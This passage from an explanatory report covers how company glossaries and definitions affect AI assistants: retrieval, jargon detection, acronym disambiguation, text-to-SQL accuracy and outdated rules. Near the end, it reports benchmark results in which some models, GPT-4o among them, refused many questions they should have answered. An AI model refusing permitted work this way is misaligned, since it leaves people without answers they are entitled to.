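An and colleagues used a model for this job because exact matching misses misspelled terms and terms that are not yet in the dictionary. Exact matching would probably work better for "amber", because software that compares every word in the notes with the glossary would find it, though it would also flag the word in "amber warning light". A company could run both checks, but no one seems to have tested the combination on familiar words like "amber".

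Later systems kept the glossary lookup but changed how they search. *Telco-oRAG* (Bornea, Ayed and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for answering questions about mobile network standards. The system rewords the question, adds definitions from the industry's official vocabulary, and searches both the standards and the web. A model then drafts possible answers, and the system adds them to the question and searches the standards again. On 500 questions about telecom terms, GPT-3.5 scored 80.2% alone, 84.8% with plain retrieval and 90.8% with the full system.

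GPT-3.5 could score 80% without help because the terms are public, so a lookup might help more with private ones. But the second search could backfire with private terms. If the draft answer wrongly describes amber clients as unhappy, the software will search for complaints.

Other recent systems let the model select what to search for and whether to search again. *SoK* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single fixed search. Given "Harlow is amber", such a model could search for the sales team's definition, but it would first have to detect that it needs one.

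### Finding the terms that need an entry

Someone has to decide which terms belong in a glossary, but people who use a term every day may no longer notice that it is jargon. Daly and Hederman (2025), in *JARGES*, tried to automate the selection for a university's search engine. Their software compares how distinctive each term is in the university's documents and in general English, and treats a large difference as a sign of jargon. Keeping only the terms that people had typed into the search engine left 547.

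This method can catch familiar words. It picked out "Blackboard", the university's online teaching system, and "Atrium", a room where student societies meet. It might also catch "amber" if the sales team uses the word much more than other people do. But it missed "Hilary", the January-to-April term, because the word is about as prominent in general English. The list included only 53 of the 126 terms in the university's "jargon buster".

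Daly and Hederman also had a language model suggest synonyms, and some were good, such as "pavilion bar" for "pav". Using the jargon scores to rank search results didn't significantly change the ranking score, which went from 0.9646 to 0.9639, where 1 is a perfect order. The test could hardly have shown a benefit, because the ranking was already nearly perfect and the data covered only the 20 most frequent searches, few of which involved jargon. For now, the method looks more useful for listing terms for staff to define.

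### One acronym, many meanings

A glossary can contain the right meaning among many wrong ones. *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (Hribach, Mechhour and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to interpret acronyms in French railway documents. One acronym, "EP", came with 11 possible meanings, including a private siding, a public inquiry, rainwater drains and a staff interview. Others had as many as 13.

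In 13.8% of the training examples, none of the listed meanings was marked correct, so a good system must be able to reject every entry. Some of these examples may be labelling errors. The paper reproduces one whose text spells out "EP embranchement particulier" (private siding), yet that option is marked wrong.

The winning system gave the models the possible meanings, glossary definitions and, for acronyms in the training data, similar examples. Its F1 score was 0.907, where 1 would mean it chose all the correct meanings and no wrong ones. Hribach and colleagues did not measure how much the glossary contributed.

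Longer lists of possible meanings seem to make it harder to choose the right one. *LELA* (2026) reports a test in which each acronym had about 200 possible meanings. The best method averaged 62.4% accuracy, ranging from 80.1% on general text to 45.5% on scientific text. A company that merges every department's glossary into one list could make some terms harder to interpret. If each entry names the team that uses it, software can narrow the list before the model chooses.

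### Definitions for database questions

The clearest measurements come from questions about company data, because a wrong definition often produces a wrong number that researchers can check. The model must translate each question into SQL, the language most databases use, and it may write a valid query that counts the wrong thing.

In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) asked three models 100 questions about a retailer's sales data and scored 99 of them. They then repeated the test with a document of about 9,000 characters that explained the company's terms and rules. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 46.5% to 68.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 45.5% to 68.7% for GPT-5.4. With the document, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 27 questions it had previously gotten wrong, but got 4 wrong that it had previously answered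 correctly.

Some of the errors were much like the one with "amber". At this company, "sales" on its own meant online sales, which the models could not have known. They also added up daily stock counts as if each day's stock were new, which gave totals about a thousand times too large. The document stated the right rule in both cases.

The two researchers work for Cube, which sells semantic-layer software. An analyst who knew the data wrote the document, so it may have been better than most companies' notes. Even with it, nearly a third of the answers were wrong. The researchers also cite an earlier benchmark, BIRD, in which one sentence of background knowledge per question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.9% to 54.9%. People's accuracy rose by about as much, from 72.4% to 93.0%.

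A semantic layer can also enforce its definitions. The model in Rumiantsau and Fokeev's test could ignore the document, but in a stricter design, the model chooses from approved terms and separate software writes the query. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) cites a test by the software company dbt in which this design scored 72.7%, against 64.5% for models that wrote their own SQL. It answered the questions its definitions covered and left the others unanswered. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, the models that wrote their own SQL in that study tended to fail by confidently giving wrong numbers. *GROUND* (2026) describes an approach that combines approved definitions with checks for seven kinds of error, such as using the wrong metric or showing people data they may not see.

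These gains shrink when the rules sit inside longer documents. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EntSQL*, collected 1,066 questions from real company logs, 96% of which required knowledge that was in neither the question nor the database's structure. On a sample of 212 questions, they compared human experts with Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. These were the percentages answered correctly:

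| | No documents | Full document | Short expert notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.1 | 14.6 | 20.3 |
| Human experts | 33.5 | 46.2 | 84.0 |

The short notes helped the experts far more than the documents did, even though the documents were only a few thousand words long. The comparison favors the notes because specialists had picked out the rules each question needed, and a real glossary cannot anticipate every question. Still, the result suggests that people also struggle to find a rule in a long document, and that a short entry is worth writing.

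Claude Code's low score even with the notes shows that missing definitions were not the only obstacle. Many questions also required long, complicated queries. Across the full set, the best system scored 33.8% on the easiest group with notes but 10.4% on the hardest.

### Learning a term from past activity

Software can sometimes work out what a term means from how people use it, as the X-SYNTH system did with "FZ", the abbreviation that Claude Opus 4.6 could not interpret. The full test by Raghavan and colleagues had 302 cases, including 210 in which a seller later filed a new opportunity. Opus 4.6 alone found 20 of the 210 and suggested 50 that were not real. With X-SYNTH, it found 130 and made 30 false suggestions. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini went from 0 to 120 with X-SYNTH, nearly matching Opus 4.6, and its false suggestions fell from 40 to 6.

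The researchers attribute much of the gain to company vocabulary, but they were testing their own company's system, X-SYNTH, and did not measure the vocabulary's effect separately. X-SYNTH also selects the most relevant activity and combines several days of it. In another of their examples, Opus 4.6 had one day of records, while X-SYNTH used four.

The method also requires software to record around 1,000 on-screen interactions per worker per day, which many employees would object to. A one-line glossary entry for FZ would have supplied the same fact. A meaning inferred from usage is also still a guess, so if half the company already uses "amber" for unhappy clients, the software could learn that meaning instead of the sales team's.

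### Definitions that have changed

Suppose the sales team labels clients "amber" if their contracts lapse within 60 days, then extends the cut-off to 90 days without updating the glossary. The glossary will still look correct as long as no client's contract is due to lapse between 60 and 90 days from now, because the old and new rules produce the same list.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with database queries in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*. In one of their examples, a company used to subtract a refund from the month it paid the refund, but now subtracts it from the month of the original sale. A January report written under the old rule stays correct until a customer returns a January purchase in February. In 63 of the 144 cases (44%) where a query broke the requested definition, the query still gave the right answer on current data.

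The researchers wrote the rules and the data themselves, so 44% is not an estimate for real companies. It does show that a correct-looking result is weak evidence that a definition is current. Zhu and colleagues then ran the queries on up to eight sets of invented records, chosen so that the possible definitions would give different results. The extra runs exposed 137 of the 144 faulty cases and raised no false alarms among 36 cases that had passed every check. A glossary's owner could run a similar test by asking whether a client with 75 days left counts as amber.

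Training a model on company documents would make updates harder than using a glossary, where an entry takes a minute to edit. *Rationale-Augmented Retrieval with Constrained LLM Re-Ranking for Task Discovery* (2025) argues that company terms change so quickly that any trained model soon becomes obsolete.

### When the documents are flawed

A search for "amber" might return both the onboarding page, with the 60-day rule, and the wiki entry about dissatisfied clients. A careful model would report that the two conflict. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models report such conflicts.

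Researchers took questions that models could answer from the supplied documents and introduced flaws, such as a contradiction, a missing fact or an ambiguous term. For example, they changed "the East India Company" to "the company" in a question and added a sentence about the Dutch East India Company, so that "the company" could mean either. If the change was slight enough, the model was still expected to answer. Otherwise, it had to refuse and give the right reason.

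With a single document, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused for the right reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%. On average, models given several documents answered 44% of the questions with contradictory sources and 57% of those with missing information. In one case, a passage about a "charging foul" in sport led models to misread a question about credit charges.

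The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the test made refusing easy, because the prompt listed possible reasons for refusing and invited the model to choose one. An office assistant usually gets no such list. Models also seem more inclined to answer when they have documents, just as they asked fewer clarifying questions when given relevant passages.

Some models refused too often. GPT-4o rarely missed a flaw in the single-document test, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason improved its refusals by less than a percentage point. Further training on preferred answers helped one family of open models, so developers can probably improve this skill. Until they do, a company should not rely on its assistant to notice that two pages disagree.

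### Writing definitions that people and models can use

The safest place for a definition is next to the term. Bornea and colleagues got their best results with passages of 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words. When a long document is split into passages that short, a definition at the top may not reach the model with a sentence from page 20. Writing "Harlow is amber (contract lapses within 60 days)" solves this problem for both models and human readers. Nobody seems to have tested this in a workplace, but the advice follows fairly directly from how retrieval works and how well models use definitions they are given.

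Writers should define a term at its first use in every document, and again in later sections of long ones. If the term has other common meanings, the definition can rule them out. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* does this in its introduction, distinguishing its use of CLM from "causal language model" and "contract lifecycle management".

A glossary entry needs a little more. For "amber", it might read:

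> **Amber** (sales team's client notes only): the client's contract lapses within 60 days. Source: sales onboarding page. Owner: head of sales operations. Last confirmed: 2 November 2026.

The scope keeps the support team from applying the sales team's meaning to its own notes, and the railway acronyms show how necessary it can be. The date matters because an outdated rule can keep producing results that look correct. It should show when someone last confirmed the definition, since fixing a typo doesn't make a rule current. The source lets a reader check whether four pages that agree all copied the same page. The owner is the person to ask, and Golden-Retriever's message about missing terms is useful only if such a person exists. No study here measured whether recording these details reduces errors, but they take little effort to record.

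It is reasonable for a company to have a model write the whole glossary if the model works from the team's own documents and quotes the sentence that defines each term. It is risky if the model fills gaps from general knowledge, because models' own glosses barely helped in Wu and Xiao's tests. A second model is a poor check, since the models that Ejaz and colleagues tested rejected many correct definitions and accepted some false ones. The company should label each AI-written entry as a draft until someone who uses the term confirms it, and preferably keep drafts out of the search index. The label is untested, and people may leave it out when they copy the entry.

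When someone finds a wrong definition, they should correct the page it came from first and then search for copies. If they correct only the slide, the assistant can still find the wiki entry. If they correct only the wiki, the two documents will disagree, and models often fail to report such conflicts. A search for "amber" will miss copies that say "at-risk clients", so it helps to ask whoever wrote the first copy where they sent it. Linking to the team's definition instead of restating it would leave fewer copies to correct, though this too is untested.
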